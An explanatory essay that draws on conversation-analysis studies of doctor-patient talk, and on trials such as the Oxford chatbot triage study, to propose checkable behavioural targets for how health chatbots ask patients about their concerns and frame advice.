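# What research on doctor–patient conversation implies for how health chatbots should talk to patients

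## How researchers study talk between doctors and patients

Conversation analysts study recordings of naturally occurring talk, turn by turn, to find out what each wording does and how the other person responds. The sociologist Harvey Sacks and his colleagues Emanuel Schegloff and Gail Jefferson developed the method in the 1960s and 1970s from recordings of everyday talk. By the early 1980s, other researchers were using it to study medical consultations. In the four decades since, they have described how patients present a problem, how doctors question them and how the two settle on a treatment.

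Many people now take the same problems to health chatbots, which talk with patients or the public about health in text or speech. These chatbots are built on large language models, software that learns to write replies from very large amounts of text. Developers have to decide how a chatbot should ask questions, explain, reassure and disagree. The research on doctors offers evidence about how these choices affect what a patient does next, although all of it comes from conversations between people.

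Before conversation analysts began studying medical visits, researchers mostly sorted what people said into categories and counted how often each occurred. Heritage and Maynard (2006), in *Problems and Prospects in the Study of Physician-Patient Interaction*, trace this work to a 1972 study of 800 visits at a children's hospital in Los Angeles, where nearly a fifth of parents left without a clear statement of what was wrong with their child. The most influential of the later schemes, the Roter Interaction Analysis System, has 39 categories. Coders can apply it without transcribing anything, which makes large studies affordable. But the counts don't show what people were talking about or when in the visit they said it. Under the scheme used in the early studies, a coder who heard a patient ask "Doctor, am I going to die?" had to code it as either asking for an opinion or showing tension. Conversation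 analysts study the question as the patient asked it, along with what the doctor did next.

### Recording, transcribing and collecting

Studies follow much the same procedure, which Parry and Land (2013) describe in *Systematically reviewing and synthesizing evidence from conversation analytic and related discursive research*. Researchers record real visits, on audio or increasingly on video, and try to intrude as little as possible. In *Communicating treatment options to older patients with advanced kidney disease*, for instance, researchers placed small cameras or dictaphones in unobtrusive spots, started them before the consultation and stayed out of the room unless the patient asked otherwise. Nobody can prove that people behave the same way when they are being recorded, but Parry and Land think there are good reasons to treat the recordings as valid in important respects.

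Analysts go through recordings of consultations and collect every instance of one kind of event, such as a doctor delivering bad news or a patient resisting a treatment. They transcribe these passages in Jefferson notation, which records pauses, overlapping speech, pace and pitch as well as words. They then compare the instances to find what usually happens, in what order, and which cases break the pattern.

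Researchers avoid reading too much into a remark mainly by looking at what the other person says next. A patient's reply to a question shows how the patient understood it, so the analyst does not have to guess. This works because many actions in conversation come in pairs. *Being in Place*, a study of first visits to cancer specialists, explains that a question creates an expectation of an answer, and that speakers notice when the answer is missing, often asking again.

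Suppose a man has come to his GP with a cough that has lasted three weeks. Part of the talk might run like this.

1. The doctor asks, "No chest pain with it?" This is a turn, one speaker's stretch of talk before the other takes over. It opens a sequence, a run of linked turns, because an answer is now due. It also has a polarity, a tilt towards yes or no, and here the tilt is towards no.
2. The man says nothing for eight tenths of a second. A plain "no" would have been easy to give at once, so the delay hints that his answer will not fit the tilt. The transcript records it to the tenth of a second.
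3. He says, "Not pain exactly. It's more tight." He starts with the "no" that the question leaned towards, then adds the part that does not fit.
4. The doctor asks, "Tight when you climb the stairs?" This next turn is the evidence of how the doctor understood line 3, namely as a symptom worth following up. Had the doctor said "Good" and moved on to fever, the same words from the patient would have counted as a "no". The new question tilts towards yes.
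5. The man says, "Yeah. That's what's been bothering me." He completes the sequence and brings out a worry that he had not mentioned when the doctor asked what brought him in.

According to Stivers and Tate (2022), in *The Role of Health Care Communication in Treatment Outcomes*, doctors typically ask about serious or unmentioned symptoms with negative wording that invites a no ("You're not coughing up blood, right?") and about symptoms the patient has already mentioned with positive wording that invites a yes ("Does your throat hurt?"). A chatbot's questions are also worded positively or negatively, but in a typed chat the software receives only the finished message, without the pause before it or the patient's tone of voice.

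### The phases of a visit and two kinds of authority

A visit for a new complaint has a regular order. After the opening, the patient presents the problem, and the doctor takes a history, carries out a physical examination, gives a diagnosis and recommends treatment before the two close the visit. Heritage and Maynard point out that medical schools teach this order, that patients learn it from childhood, and that both parties keep fairly closely to the boundaries between its stages. This shared order lets researchers compare one diagnosis with another instead of averaging over whole visits.

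Conversations with software follow this order only in part. In *Modeling the Conversation with Digital Health Assistants in Adherence Apps*, researchers studied assistants that help patients keep to a prescribed treatment and judged the follow-up visit the closest match, because the treatment has already been prescribed. A general chatbot cannot examine anyone, and its users can start at any phase, for example by pasting in a test result or asking whether two drugs are safe to take together. A chatbot can therefore follow a recommendation such as "say this during the examination" only if it is moved to another point in the conversation.

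Two kinds of authority matter in every phase. Epistemic authority is the right to know something and state it as fact. Deontic authority is, in a definition Stivers and Tate quote, the "right to determine others' future actions". Doctors have epistemic authority over disease and treatment because of their training. They exercise deontic authority when they recommend a drug, a test or a change of habits, and the law strengthens that authority by reserving prescriptions to them. Patients have epistemic authority over their own pain, habits and home lives, which is one reason doctors find it awkward to advise on drinking or diet.

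When a doctor announces a diagnosis, most patients say little, and neither party treats that as disagreement. Silence after a treatment recommendation is treated differently, because the patient decides whether to take the pills. Stivers and Tate describe how doctors who hear no "okay" justify the recommendation, ask whether it sounds all right, or sometimes change it. Doctors can also claim more or less authority through their wording. For example, "I am starting you on" a drug gives the patient less say than "you could try" it.

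The balance of authority between doctors and patients has shifted since the 1950s and 1960s, when doctors mostly announced decisions and patients mostly went along. Critics blamed that style for patients' failure to follow treatment, policy makers pressed for shared decisions, and the internet gave patients more medical knowledge. Stivers and Tate warn against overstating the change, since most patients still do not contest what the doctor tells them. A general-purpose chatbot can phrase a diagnosis exactly as a doctor would, but it has little deontic authority (the right to decide what should be done) because it cannot write a prescription or order a scan.

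### How much evidence there is, and how strong

Barnes and Woods (2024), in *Communication in Primary Healthcare*, searched for every conversation-analytic study of treatment for minor illness and long-term conditions in primary care. They found 177, published between 1981 and 2022, from 16 countries and in 17 languages, four of which are varieties of English. About two thirds of the studies came from the United States (69) or the United Kingdom (52), and low- and middle-income countries hardly appear. Since practices differ between countries, a pattern found in the United States is weak evidence about how doctors and patients talk in Nigeria. Older patients, children and people who lack the capacity to consent are also under-represented, and researchers often did not report patients' ethnicity or social class.

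The studies vary widely in size. Several cover a single patient, while one American study covers 1,194 children. Barnes and Woods did not grade the studies for quality, and they excluded studies of hospital care, preventive care, palliative care and simulated consultations. Almost none of the studies follow patients over time.

Claims from this literature have three levels of strength, and how well supported a recommendation for chatbots is depends on which level it relies on. Most of the 177 studies describe conversations in detail. With a good collection of examples, an analyst can show how patients respond to a certain question and what they do when it does not suit them. This is solid evidence of how the wording affects the conversation, but it does not measure how often the effect occurs or whether anything changes after the patient goes home.

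Researchers test whether a conversational practice is associated with an outcome by coding the practice and counting it across many conversations. Heritage and Maynard argue that such codes hold up well in statistical analysis because analysts have already checked them, case by case, against how listeners responded. In one of their examples, doctors telephoned a colleague on behalf of an insurer to decide whether it would pay for an operation. Some reviewers opened by asking for specific missing information, while others asked an open-ended question, as if consulting a colleague about a case. The odds of approval were three times higher after the open-ended question, although the decision was supposed to depend on formal criteria.

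When researchers code recorded conversations and find that a type of wording is associated with a type of response, they can't assume that the wording caused the response, because speakers choose their words to suit the listener. For example, Stivers and Tate report that patients resist treatment more often when the doctor proposes or offers it than when the doctor simply announces it. The softer wording may encourage resistance, or doctors may soften their wording when they already expect resistance. Researchers can't easily distinguish these explanations using recordings of ordinary practice.

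A randomised trial can show whether wording makes a difference, because it assigns the wording at random. Such tests are rare. Barnes and Woods name two interventions in American primary care that grew out of conversation analysis. One was an experiment comparing two versions of a question about further concerns, which differed by one word. The other was a randomised trial of a distance-learning programme to reduce inappropriate antibiotic prescribing.

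### From wording to outcome: offers of weight-loss support

Albury, Webb and colleagues (2023), in *Relationship between clinician language and the success of behavioral weight loss interventions*, examined whether one choice of wording by GPs was related to patients' weight a year later. They analysed 246 recordings of 87 GPs from an English trial in which GPs offered a free place on a 12-week weight-loss programme to patients with obesity who had come about something else. The GPs were trained in what to offer but spoke in their own way. Half of the conversations lasted less than 80 seconds.

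The researchers found that GPs delivered the offer as good news, bad news or neutral news. GPs who treated it as good news called the programme a "chance" or a "good opportunity", talked about its benefits and played down the effort. They spoke quickly, with an audible smile, and rarely mentioned obesity or body mass index. Those who treated it as bad news opened with the patient's body mass index as a problem, stressed how much work lay ahead, and hesitated.

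Analysts coded only what the GP said before the patient first reacted, so that the patient's enthusiasm could not influence the label. The analysts did not know which patients had gone on to lose weight. A second analyst recoded 20 conversations and agreed on 18. In the table, the attendance rates and the bad-news weight figure come from Medical Xpress' *Patients more likely to lose weight if physicians offer advice* (2023), a news report on the study. The other weight figures come from the researchers.

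| How the GP framed the offer | Conversations | Patients who attended | Average weight loss at 12 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| Good news | 62 | 87% | 4.8 kg |
| Bad news | 82 | under half | 2.7 kg |
| Neutral | 102 | under half | 1.2 kg |

After adjustment for age, sex, ethnicity, starting weight and local deprivation, attendance was 45 percentage points higher with good news than with neutral news (95% confidence interval 34 to 56). The difference in weight was 3.6 kg, but this estimate was much less precise (0.6 to 6.6 kg). Average weight loss did not differ reliably between patients who heard good news and those who heard bad news. Among enrolled patients with follow-up data, those who had heard good news lost 4.8 kg on average, compared with 5.9 kg for those who had heard bad news, so any effect of the framing was to get more people to attend.

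The evidence that framing affected outcomes is weaker than the trial setting suggests, because patients were randomly assigned to receive the offer but not to a particular framing. GPs may have sounded more positive with patients who seemed keen, and Albury and colleagues had no information on how well doctor and patient knew each other or on the patients' other illnesses. Outcome data were missing for 57 people. The finding is an association between outcomes and how researchers coded the GPs' talk. It is unusually good evidence of its kind, but the researchers want a trial of framing. They also note that the finding fits poorly with national guidance in England, which tells clinicians to discuss the "effort and commitment" that losing weight takes, a typical feature of the bad-news style.

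One further result bears directly on chatbots. Patients were about equally satisfied whichever framing they had heard.

### What this means for specifying a chatbot

Many people already use chatbots for health questions. Casino, Martínez-Ballesté and Batista (2026), in *Emotional and Literacy Adaptation in Large Language Model–Based Medical Guidance*, cite estimates that about 22% of American adults, and 32% of those aged 18 to 29, use AI chatbots for health care at least occasionally. More than 5% of messages to ChatGPT concern health, and over 40 million people a day use it to look for health information.

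A chatbot's manner of speaking comes mainly from training and written instructions. During training, people compare or score sample replies, and the developer adjusts the model to produce more of what they rate highly. Later, the developer or a company that builds a health service on the model adds instructions about tone, length and limits, which users usually do not see. The weight-loss study gives reason for caution about ratings, because patients rated three framings alike even though attendance differed about twofold. People who score single replies for how good they seem could easily miss such a difference too.

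Written instructions change a model's tone, though unevenly. Casino and colleagues gave four models one patient profile and one question, and asked for replies at five levels of emotional sensitivity and three levels of literacy. The replies almost always matched the requested literacy level, but matched the requested emotional tone less consistently. When the models classified their own replies, they often labelled the bluntest and the simplest ones "normal". The test used a single scenario and no patients, so it shows that developers can steer tone but not which tone would help patients.

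A behavioural target is a checkable statement of what a chatbot should do, in what situation, at what point in the conversation, and with what exceptions. An instruction such as "be warm" is too vague for anyone to test whether a chatbot has followed it. The weight-loss study can illustrate the four parts of a behavioural target.

- Situation: an adult user has obesity, has come about something else, and could join a weight-loss programme with good evidence behind it.
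- Action: in its first message on the subject, the chatbot presents the programme as an opportunity and names a benefit, before any figure for body mass index and before any warning.
- Exception: if the user asks about the risks of their weight, or reports a symptom or reading that needs attention, the chatbot deals with that first and plainly. If the user mentions an eating disorder, it does not make the offer.
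- Check: two reviewers who do not know what the user did next read the transcript and mark whether the benefit came first. The developer also compares enrolment under this wording and a neutral one, with chance deciding which users see which.

The action leaves out part of what the successful GPs did. They also played down health problems, describing blood pressure as a "bit borderline", and made light of the effort involved. A chatbot that copied them could mislead its users about both. Text also has no equivalent of the GPs' smiling voice. No one tested the reduced version of the good-news style that remains in the clinic, so the enrolment comparison in the check is needed before a developer relies on it.

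## Getting patients to say everything they came for

Stivers and Tate report that patients bring an average of three concerns to a primary care visit, but that a typical opening question, such as "What can I do for you today?", often brings out just one. A concern can be a symptom, a worry or a request, such as for a repeat prescription. *The elicitation and management of multiple health concerns in GP consultations* (Stuart, Leydon and colleagues, 2018) reports a lower average of 2.1 concerns per visit, based on 185 recorded visits to GPs in southern England. Patients had more than one concern in 63% of those visits. When a concern goes unmentioned, the patient may get worse, worry for longer or have to come back.

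### The opening question and the first interruption

Some doctors open a visit with a general question, while others ask the patient to confirm a complaint the doctor already knows about, as in "Sore throat, huh?" In *The structure of patients' presenting concerns*, Heritage and Robinson (2006) sorted these openings into types and found that general questions drew longer accounts from patients. In visits by 142 patients to 28 doctors, Robinson and Heritage (2006) found that patients rated doctors as better listeners when the visit opened with a general question. They concluded that patients want the chance to explain a problem in their own time and terms, however much they end up saying.

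Most chatbots already let users start with whatever they like, by typing into an empty box. A chatbot loses that advantage if it starts with a menu of symptoms or a guess based on an earlier conversation ("Is this about your knee again?").

Patients get little time to answer the doctor's opening question. Citing studies from 1984, 1999 and 2006, Robinson, Tate and Heritage (2016) report in *Agenda-setting revisited* that patients have about 20 seconds before the doctor starts taking the history. Naykky Singh Ospina led a 2018 American study of 112 encounters. According to the Canadian medical journal CMAJ, the doctor asked why the patient was there in about one in three of those encounters, and the median time before the doctor interrupted the answer was 11 seconds.

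These figures show that doctors take control of the conversation early. They are poor evidence that doctors have become more impatient since 1984, because the studies covered different kinds of doctor. The 2018 sample included specialists, who asked about the patient's concerns in 20% of encounters, compared with 49% for primary care doctors. Specialists often already know the reason for the visit from a referral letter. The timings also don't show what else the patient would have said, or whether it came out later.

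Sending a long, complete answer to the user's first sentence can have much the same effect as interrupting, because the user then has an answer to read and no obvious place to add anything.

### How often doctors ask what else, and when

Robinson and colleagues also measured how often doctors ask for more, using 407 American visits for new problems, recorded between 2000 and 2005 with 85 doctors. In 32% of the visits, the doctor asked at least one question that could have brought out something further. Many of these questions asked only whether the patient had other questions. Doctors asked about further concerns, problems or issues in 18% of visits, and did so before the end of history-taking in 5%. Textbooks recommend asking straight after the patient has described the first problem, but doctors did so only three times. Two in five doctors never asked any of their patients.

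The table shows what patients did when doctors asked. An "item" can be a new medical concern or a request for a prescription or test result.

| What the doctor asked for, and when | Times asked | Patient raised any item | Patient raised a new medical concern |
|---|---|---|---|
| Concerns, before the end of the history | 22 | 11 (50%) | 7 |
| Concerns, later in the visit | 51 | 12 (24%) | 6 |
| "Questions", nearly always late | 58 | 4 (7%) | 0 |
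| A second or third request, later in the visit | 25 | 0 | 0 |

Patients seem to think "Any questions?" means questions about what the doctor has just told them. Late in a visit, they may also take it as a sign that the doctor is finishing. Stuart and colleagues cite earlier conversation analysis research that reached this conclusion.

The early questions look twice as productive as the late ones, but there were only 22 of them, and the doctors chose when to ask. They may have asked early when a patient seemed to have more to say. Robinson and colleagues also had no list of what each patient had hoped to discuss, so a "no" could mean that the patient was holding something back or had nothing left to raise.

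The choice of noun can narrow the answer too. In *How patients understand physicians' solicitations of additional concerns*, Robinson and Heritage (2016) studied 144 recorded visits and found that the wording of questions about additional concerns can steer patients away from problems a doctor has already diagnosed, including many chronic illnesses. Someone with diabetes who is asked about other "concerns" may think only of new ones. A chatbot can avoid this by mentioning both new and existing problems.

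### "Something else" or "anything else"

In *Reducing patients' unmet concerns in primary care*, Heritage, Robinson and colleagues (2007) tested whether the question itself makes a difference by controlling who asked what. They studied 20 family doctors and 224 patients who had come about an acute problem. Half of the practices were in Los Angeles County and half in a midsized town in Pennsylvania.

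Before the visit, each patient filled in a survey listing what they wanted to discuss. Each doctor first saw four patients in the usual way. The researchers then randomly assigned each doctor one of two questions to ask in about seven more visits. One question asked whether there was "anything else" the patient wanted to address that day. The second was identical except that it used "something" instead of "anything". Doctors learned their question from a training video. They asked it after the patient had presented the main problem, while looking directly at the patient. The researchers filmed the visits and counted a concern as unmet if the patient had listed it in the survey but nobody addressed it during the visit.

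The US Agency for Healthcare Research and Quality, which funded the trial, summarizes some of the figures in *Changing one word in a question from the doctor can dramatically reduce…*. In the ordinary visits, 37% of patients who had listed more than one concern left with a non-trivial concern unmet. Doctors had asked fewer than 5% of these patients whether they had other concerns. When doctors asked about "something else", 90% of patients with more than one concern said yes, compared with 53% when doctors asked about "anything else".

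Heritage and colleagues found that asking about "something else" eliminated 78% of unmet concerns compared with ordinary visits. The odds ratio of 0.154 implies that the share of patients leaving with an unmet concern fell from 37% to about 8%. The researchers could not distinguish the effect of "anything else" from that of ordinary practice (p = 0.12). Visits did not get longer with either question. Neither question led patients to raise more concerns that were missing from their lists, which suggests that "something else" brought out worries patients already had rather than prompting new ones.

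The explanation lies in grammar. English speakers say "I don't have any pain" but not "I have any pain", because "any" belongs mostly in negative sentences and "some" in positive ones. A question with "anything" therefore implies that the expected answer is no, and a patient with a second problem has to go against that expectation. A patient who already doubts whether the problem is worth the doctor's time can easily say "no, that's it".

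Only ten doctors used each question, and all of them had volunteered. The trial covered only acute visits, so its results may not apply to check-ups for long-term illnesses. The p-value of 0.12 for "anything else" does not rule out a weaker effect that a trial this small could not detect. The researchers measured whether someone addressed the concern, not whether the patient's health improved.

### A second trial with a different result

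A similar British study did not find the effect. *Findings from a feasibility study to improve GP elicitation of patient concerns* (Leydon, Stuart and colleagues, 2018) recruited 320 patients and randomly assigned 21 GPs to ask about "any other concerns", to ask about "some other concerns", or to carry on as usual. The wording made no apparent difference to how many concerns patients discussed or how satisfied they were.

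The question had little room to help, however, because patients were already raising nearly all of their concerns. Of the 252 patients with complete answers, only nine reported discussing fewer concerns than they had planned. Three of the nine had seen a GP in the usual-care group, four had heard the question with "some" and two had heard it with "any". In visits where the GP didn't ask the question as trained, about half of the patients brought up a further concern or mentioned a list without being asked.

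The two trials also differ in ways that make direct comparison unreliable. The British patients were older, many had long-standing problems, and they paid nothing to see a GP. More than four in five reported high health literacy. The British team relied on patients' own counts of their concerns before and after the visit, so if a patient dropped a planned concern and raised an unplanned one, it would look as if nothing had been missed. The wording also differed. "Are there some other concerns that you'd like to discuss today?" sounds odd in English, whereas "Is there something else?" does not. The British study was designed to find out whether a full trial was feasible, and the researchers reported only descriptive statistics.

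Leydon and colleagues suggest that when doctors ask may matter more than which word they use, and their recordings support part of this. Stuart and colleagues analysed 185 of the recordings and found that patients volunteered 90 additional concerns when the GP was already discussing treatment or further tests. Of these, 65 came from visits without the trained question, which made up only about half of the sample. Asking early moved concerns forward to a point where the GP could plan for them. But neither trial shows that early timing alone reduces unmet concerns. Doctors in the American trial also asked "anything else" early, with no clear benefit.

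"Something else" is still the better choice for a chatbot, since one trial supports it, the other found no harm, and it takes no extra effort. But the effect could be smaller in text, because the American doctors looked at the patient as they asked, and a doctor who hears a hesitant "no" can wait or ask again.

### Google's test of an assistant that asks before it answers

The closest evidence about chatbots comes from Google. For *Towards Better Health Conversations*, Sayres, Hao and colleagues (2025) ran four studies in which 163 Americans discussed their own health questions with experimental assistants. The researchers wanted to know whether people value "context-seeking", where the assistant asks about the user's situation instead of relying on what the user happens to type.

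In initial interviews, ten people with unexplained symptoms each tried an assistant that answered at once and another that asked questions for at least four turns before answering. Eight preferred the assistant that asked questions first, and one person said it felt more like talking to a doctor.

A later version of the assistant, tested on a wider range of questions, gave long replies and placed its own questions inconsistently among the information. Only one person in ten answered those questions directly. Some had not noticed them, and one man thought they were rhetorical and meant for him to think about by himself. The researchers then put the assistant's questions in the main column of the screen and its current best answer in a column beside them.

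In the largest study, 130 people used both this redesigned assistant and an ordinary one, Gemini 2.5 Flash, in random order and without being told which was which. They spent at least three minutes with each. The redesigned assistant asked a question in about 96% of its first replies, and the ordinary one in about 10%. Participants preferred the redesigned assistant for helpfulness, the relevance of its questions, and how well it fitted their situation and understood their goal. They had no clear preference on ease of use, efficiency or which they would choose next time.

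The researchers changed the questions and the screen layout together, so they cannot say how much each contributed. They measured what users thought of the conversation, but not whether the advice was right or whether anyone acted on it. People can be equally satisfied with conversations that lead to different results, as in the weight-loss study in the previous section. Sayres and colleagues also cite work in which models performed worse when told to ask clarifying questions.

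Google also tested a different kind of question from the one Heritage and colleagues tested. Google's assistant asked for more detail about what the user had already asked, for example whether someone with an unusual test result had recently had an infection or surgery. Doctors do the same when they take a history, as does AMIE, a Google research system that takes medical histories by text. These questions don't invite the user to bring up a second problem, so Robinson and colleagues left them out of their count. A chatbot can ask ten good questions about a headache without learning that the user is also worried about something else.

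### Writing concerns down before a visit

Some patients use a chatbot to prepare for a doctor's visit. *More than Decision Support* (Cao, Ji and colleagues, 2026) asked 25 patients to keep diaries for four weeks about how they used chatbots while seeking care, and then interviewed them. The researchers identified four roles for the chatbots: supporting decisions, giving emotional support, making sense of medical information and helping patients communicate with clinicians. For the last of these, patients used chatbots to prepare questions for a visit. The study had no comparison group, so it cannot show that these patients told their doctors more than they would have otherwise.

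Research on paper and online forms suggests that writing can help. *The person-based development and realist evaluation of a pre-consultation form* describes patients who found worries such as low mood hard to say aloud, but raised them because a form included direct questions about them. One woman with lupus thought the pain in her side might come from her liver, but hesitated to say so to a GP for fear of seeming to tell the doctor what they should know.

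A chatbot can ask the same kind of direct question, and at the end it can give the user a short list of concerns to take to the appointment. But if the list contains only the first problem the user typed, the doctor may start from the same incomplete account as before.

### How many questions to ask

Developers have good reason to worry that extra questions will tire people or drive them away. A patient who has travelled to see a doctor will usually stay to the end of the visit, while someone typing on a phone can close the chat.

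Neither question lengthened visits in the American trial. In the British study, visits averaged 11.6 minutes in the "some" group and 10.2 in each of the other groups, which the researchers did not consider a meaningful difference. GPs also dealt with 95% of the concerns that patients raised, so asking for more did not overwhelm them.

The evidence from Google is less clear. Conversations about the cause of a symptom lasted about five turns with the assistant that asked questions and just over three with the ordinary one. On other topics, such as diet or a known condition, they were about the same length, or perhaps a little shorter. The people who preferred the ordinary assistant tended to want a full answer straight away and finished in a turn or two. But the participants had agreed to spend three minutes with each assistant, so the study is weak evidence of how many people would otherwise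 have given up.

Epstein, Mauksch and colleagues (2008), in *Have You Really Addressed Your Patient's Concerns?*, tell doctors to keep asking "something else?" early in the visit until the patient says no, because the first concern is not always the most important. But in the 407 American visits, 25 second and third requests brought out nothing. This doesn't refute the advice, since those requests came later in the visit and some patients may have had nothing left to add. It does suggest that a chatbot gains little by asking again after a clear no.

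A chatbot can also pick up concerns without asking. Barnes and Woods describe patients who slip a worry into their answer to a routine history question. In Danish check-ups for people with several long-term conditions, most doctors responded minimally to such worries and carried on with the medical agenda. A user who writes "no fever, but I've hardly slept since my dad's diagnosis" has raised a worry the chatbot should take up, even though it asked only about fever.

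No one has tested how many questions a health chatbot should ask before it answers. In Google's first study, the assistant that asked questions first was instructed to ask between four and ten, and most of the ten volunteers accepted the wait for unexplained symptoms. A chatbot may not need to ask anything before answering a question about a drug's side effects.

### A message about headaches

A hypothetical 34-year-old woman writes that she has had a headache most afternoons for three weeks, and asks whether she can take ibuprofen every day. She does not mention that her period is two weeks late, because she has been trying not to think about it and does not connect it with the headaches.

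One chatbot replies with 400 words on tension headaches, screen time, fluids, safe doses of ibuprofen and symptoms that need urgent care. Midway through, it mentions that ibuprofen may not suit people who are pregnant or have kidney disease. It ends, "Let me know if you have any other questions!" She reads the dose and closes the window. The chatbot asks for questions rather than concerns, uses the word "any", and asks only after giving her the answer she wanted.

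Another chatbot first asks whether any of her headaches were sudden and severe, followed a knock to the head, or came with fever, a stiff neck, weakness or confusion, and tells her to get emergency help if so. When she says none of this applies, it writes, "I'll come to the ibuprofen in a moment. Is there something else you want to sort out today, either new or something you've had for a while?" She replies that her period is late.

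Her second concern, the late period, changes the answer to the first. Doctors generally advise against ibuprofen in pregnancy unless a clinician has recommended it, so the chatbot can suggest a pregnancy test before she takes any more and explain what to do about the headaches in the meantime. The question adds one message and makes the late period easier to mention, though she might still have kept it to herself.

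### The target

The behavioural target below covers how the chatbot should ask patients about further concerns. The timing and wording of the question come from research on doctors, and the idea of asking it in a short, separate message comes from Google's interviews.

- Situation: a user starts a conversation about a symptom or health problem of their own, or of someone they care for.
- Action: after any urgent safety question and before its first full answer, the chatbot asks once whether there is "something else" the user wants to deal with, and mentions both new and long-standing problems. The question ends a short message and does not share it with other questions. If the user adds a concern, the chatbot deals with the more urgent one first and returns to the other before the conversation ends.
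- Exceptions: if the user describes an emergency, the chatbot directs them to help and asks nothing that would delay it. If the user wants a single fact, has already given a list or has asked for a quick answer, the chatbot answers first. After a clear no it does not ask again, but it still takes up any worry the user mentions in passing.
- Check: users privately list their concerns before they start. The developer assigns them at random to a chatbot that asks about "something else", one that asks about "anything else" or one that does not ask. Reviewers who do not know which version a user had compare the list with the transcript and count the concerns left unaddressed. The developer also counts how many users leave before they get an answer, and drops the question if those losses outweigh the concerns it brings out.

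## What went wrong when the public asked chatbots for medical advice

Between August and October 2024, researchers at the Oxford Internet Institute tested whether a chatbot helps people work out what might be wrong with them and where to seek care. People who used a chatbot chose the right kind of care about as often as people who looked things up as they usually would, and they were worse at naming a condition that could explain the symptoms. Yet the same models nearly always named such a condition when the researchers gave them the whole case. In *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, Bean, Payne and colleagues (2026) attribute much of this drop in performance to the conversations between people and models.

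### The Oxford trial

Three doctors wrote ten scenarios about common illnesses, each describing the patient's recent symptoms, life and medical history. Some details were irrelevant, so that participants had to decide what mattered. The doctors revised each scenario until they agreed on the right level of care from five options: self-care, a routine GP appointment, urgent primary care, an accident and emergency department, or an ambulance. Four other doctors, who did not know the intended answers, listed the conditions that could explain each case.

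The researchers recruited 1,298 adults in the United Kingdom and asked them to treat each scenario as if it were happening to them at home. They randomly assigned each participant to use GPT-4o from OpenAI, Llama 3 from Meta, Command R+ from Cohere, or whatever they would normally use. Most people in the last group, the controls, used a search engine or went straight to a website they trusted, usually the National Health Service's. Each participant completed up to two scenarios, which gave 600 answers per group. Participants had to say which service they needed and name every condition that had influenced their choice. The researchers counted the named conditions as correct if at least one was on the doctors' list.

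To test the models without participants, the researchers also gave each one the full text of the scenarios and asked the same two questions.

| Model | Named a relevant condition, given the full case | Mentioned one while talking with a participant | Chose the right level of care, given the full case |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 94.7% | 65.7% | 64.7% |
| Llama 3 | 99.2% | 67.0% | 48.8% |
| Command R+ | 90.8% | 73.2% | 55.5% |

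Participants using these models named a relevant condition in fewer than 34.5% of cases. The control group's odds of naming one were 1.76 times as high (95% confidence interval 1.45 to 2.13), which implies that it did so in somewhat under half of cases. The control group was also more likely to name one of the dangerous conditions the doctors had flagged.

The groups did not differ reliably in how often they chose the right level of care. About 43% of all answers were right, compared with the 20% expected from guessing. People in every group tended to choose less urgent care than the doctors had.

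The scoring may exaggerate the gap between the models alone and the people using them. An answer counted as correct if any condition in it matched, so longer lists had a better chance, and participants named only 1.33 conditions on average. But the same rule applied to the control group, which still did better than the chatbot users. The models were also much worse at choosing a level of care than at naming conditions. Even if every participant had described the case perfectly and followed the advice, many would have chosen the wrong level of care.

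### Where the information was lost

The first loss in the table is between what the models named when given the full case and what they mentioned in conversation. The most likely reason is that participants left out information. Bean and colleagues read 30 transcripts, one for each combination of model and scenario, and found that 16 of the opening messages contained only part of the necessary information. In seven of those conversations, the user mentioned more symptoms later, either unprompted or because the model asked.

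Patients often don't know which symptoms matter, so doctors take a history to get the details they leave out. A chatbot that answers without asking questions first leaves users to work out what to mention.

Some participants narrowed the conversation further by asking closed questions, such as "Could this be related to stress?" This question contains a candidate diagnosis, the patient's own suggestion of what is wrong. A doctor can take it as a sign of what the patient has in mind and continue taking the history. If a chatbot only discusses stress, the user may never hear about other possible causes.

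Participants also failed to use much of what the models told them. The models mentioned a relevant condition in roughly two thirds of conversations or more, but participants included one in their final answers only about half as often. On average, a model suggested 2.21 conditions per conversation, of which 34% were correct. The conditions participants named in their final answers were correct 38.7% of the time, so participants were barely better than chance at picking out the correct suggestions. Two participants seem to have judged the advice as they would judge a person's, and one of them explained that "the AI seemed pretty confident".

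The models also made mistakes. Two users described the symptoms of a subarachnoid haemorrhage, a bleed around the brain, in very similar words. One was correctly told to seek emergency care, but the other was told to lie down in a dark room. In another conversation, a model gave a British participant part of an American phone number and then the Australian emergency number. Some users noticed errors and steered the conversation away from them, but users can't be expected to recognise that a headache is an emergency when the chatbot recommends rest.

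The models' scores on medical exam questions did not predict how well people did when using them. The researchers tested the models on 236 exam questions about the conditions in the scenarios. In some cases, a model scored above 80% on questions about a condition, but fewer than 20% of the people using it for that condition succeeded. Language models playing the patients also did better than real participants, which makes them a doubtful substitute for people in safety tests.

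The problem also affects doctors. Bean and colleagues cite a study in which doctors who used a language model did only slightly better than doctors without one, and both groups did worse than the model alone.

### Rating the chatbots by a standard for future doctors

The researchers published the trial's 1,800 transcripts as the HELP-Med dataset. In *How sensitive do we want AI to be?*, Amelung, Bean and colleagues (2026) rated twelve of them with an instrument that medical schools have used to assess how applicants deal with patients. Two raters marked each dialogue plus, neutral or minus on four scales, without knowing which model was used or whether the participant had chosen correctly.

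| Scale | What the raters looked for | How the chatbots did |
|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity | Empathy, acceptance, and a feeling of safety | Mixed: mostly polite and factual, with sympathy often at the wrong moment |
| Structuring | Timely, targeted questions, clear priorities, and information suited to the patient | Poor |
| Non-intrusiveness | Room for patients to decide for themselves, and efforts to involve them | Mixed: the chatbots recommended rather than ordered, but seldom drew users in |
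| Non-hostility | Control of one's own negative emotions | Strong, except where a chatbot refused to help or ignored a question |

None of the eight dialogues with GPT-4o or Llama 3 received a plus for structuring, and three received a minus. According to Amelung and colleagues, this meant users had to organise scattered and sometimes conflicting information and judge the urgency of their own case while managing their alarm.

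The instrument is an awkward fit for chatbots. It was designed for video recordings of people, so the raters had to leave out everything non-verbal, and rating non-hostility makes sense only for a speaker with emotions to control. When one chatbot failed to reply, one rater treated it as a technical fault and the other as hostile behaviour. The raters settled such differences by discussion.

The sample is also only twelve conversations, and they aren't typical. Amelung and colleagues took two of the ten scenarios and, for each model and scenario, picked the longest conversation with a correct outcome and the longest with an incorrect one. A conversation may run long because the user has to keep asking, so this sample could make structuring look worse than it usually was. No doctors did the same task for comparison. The ratings illustrate how conversations can go wrong, but they can't be used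 to estimate how often that happens.

### "Do I need to be seen today?"

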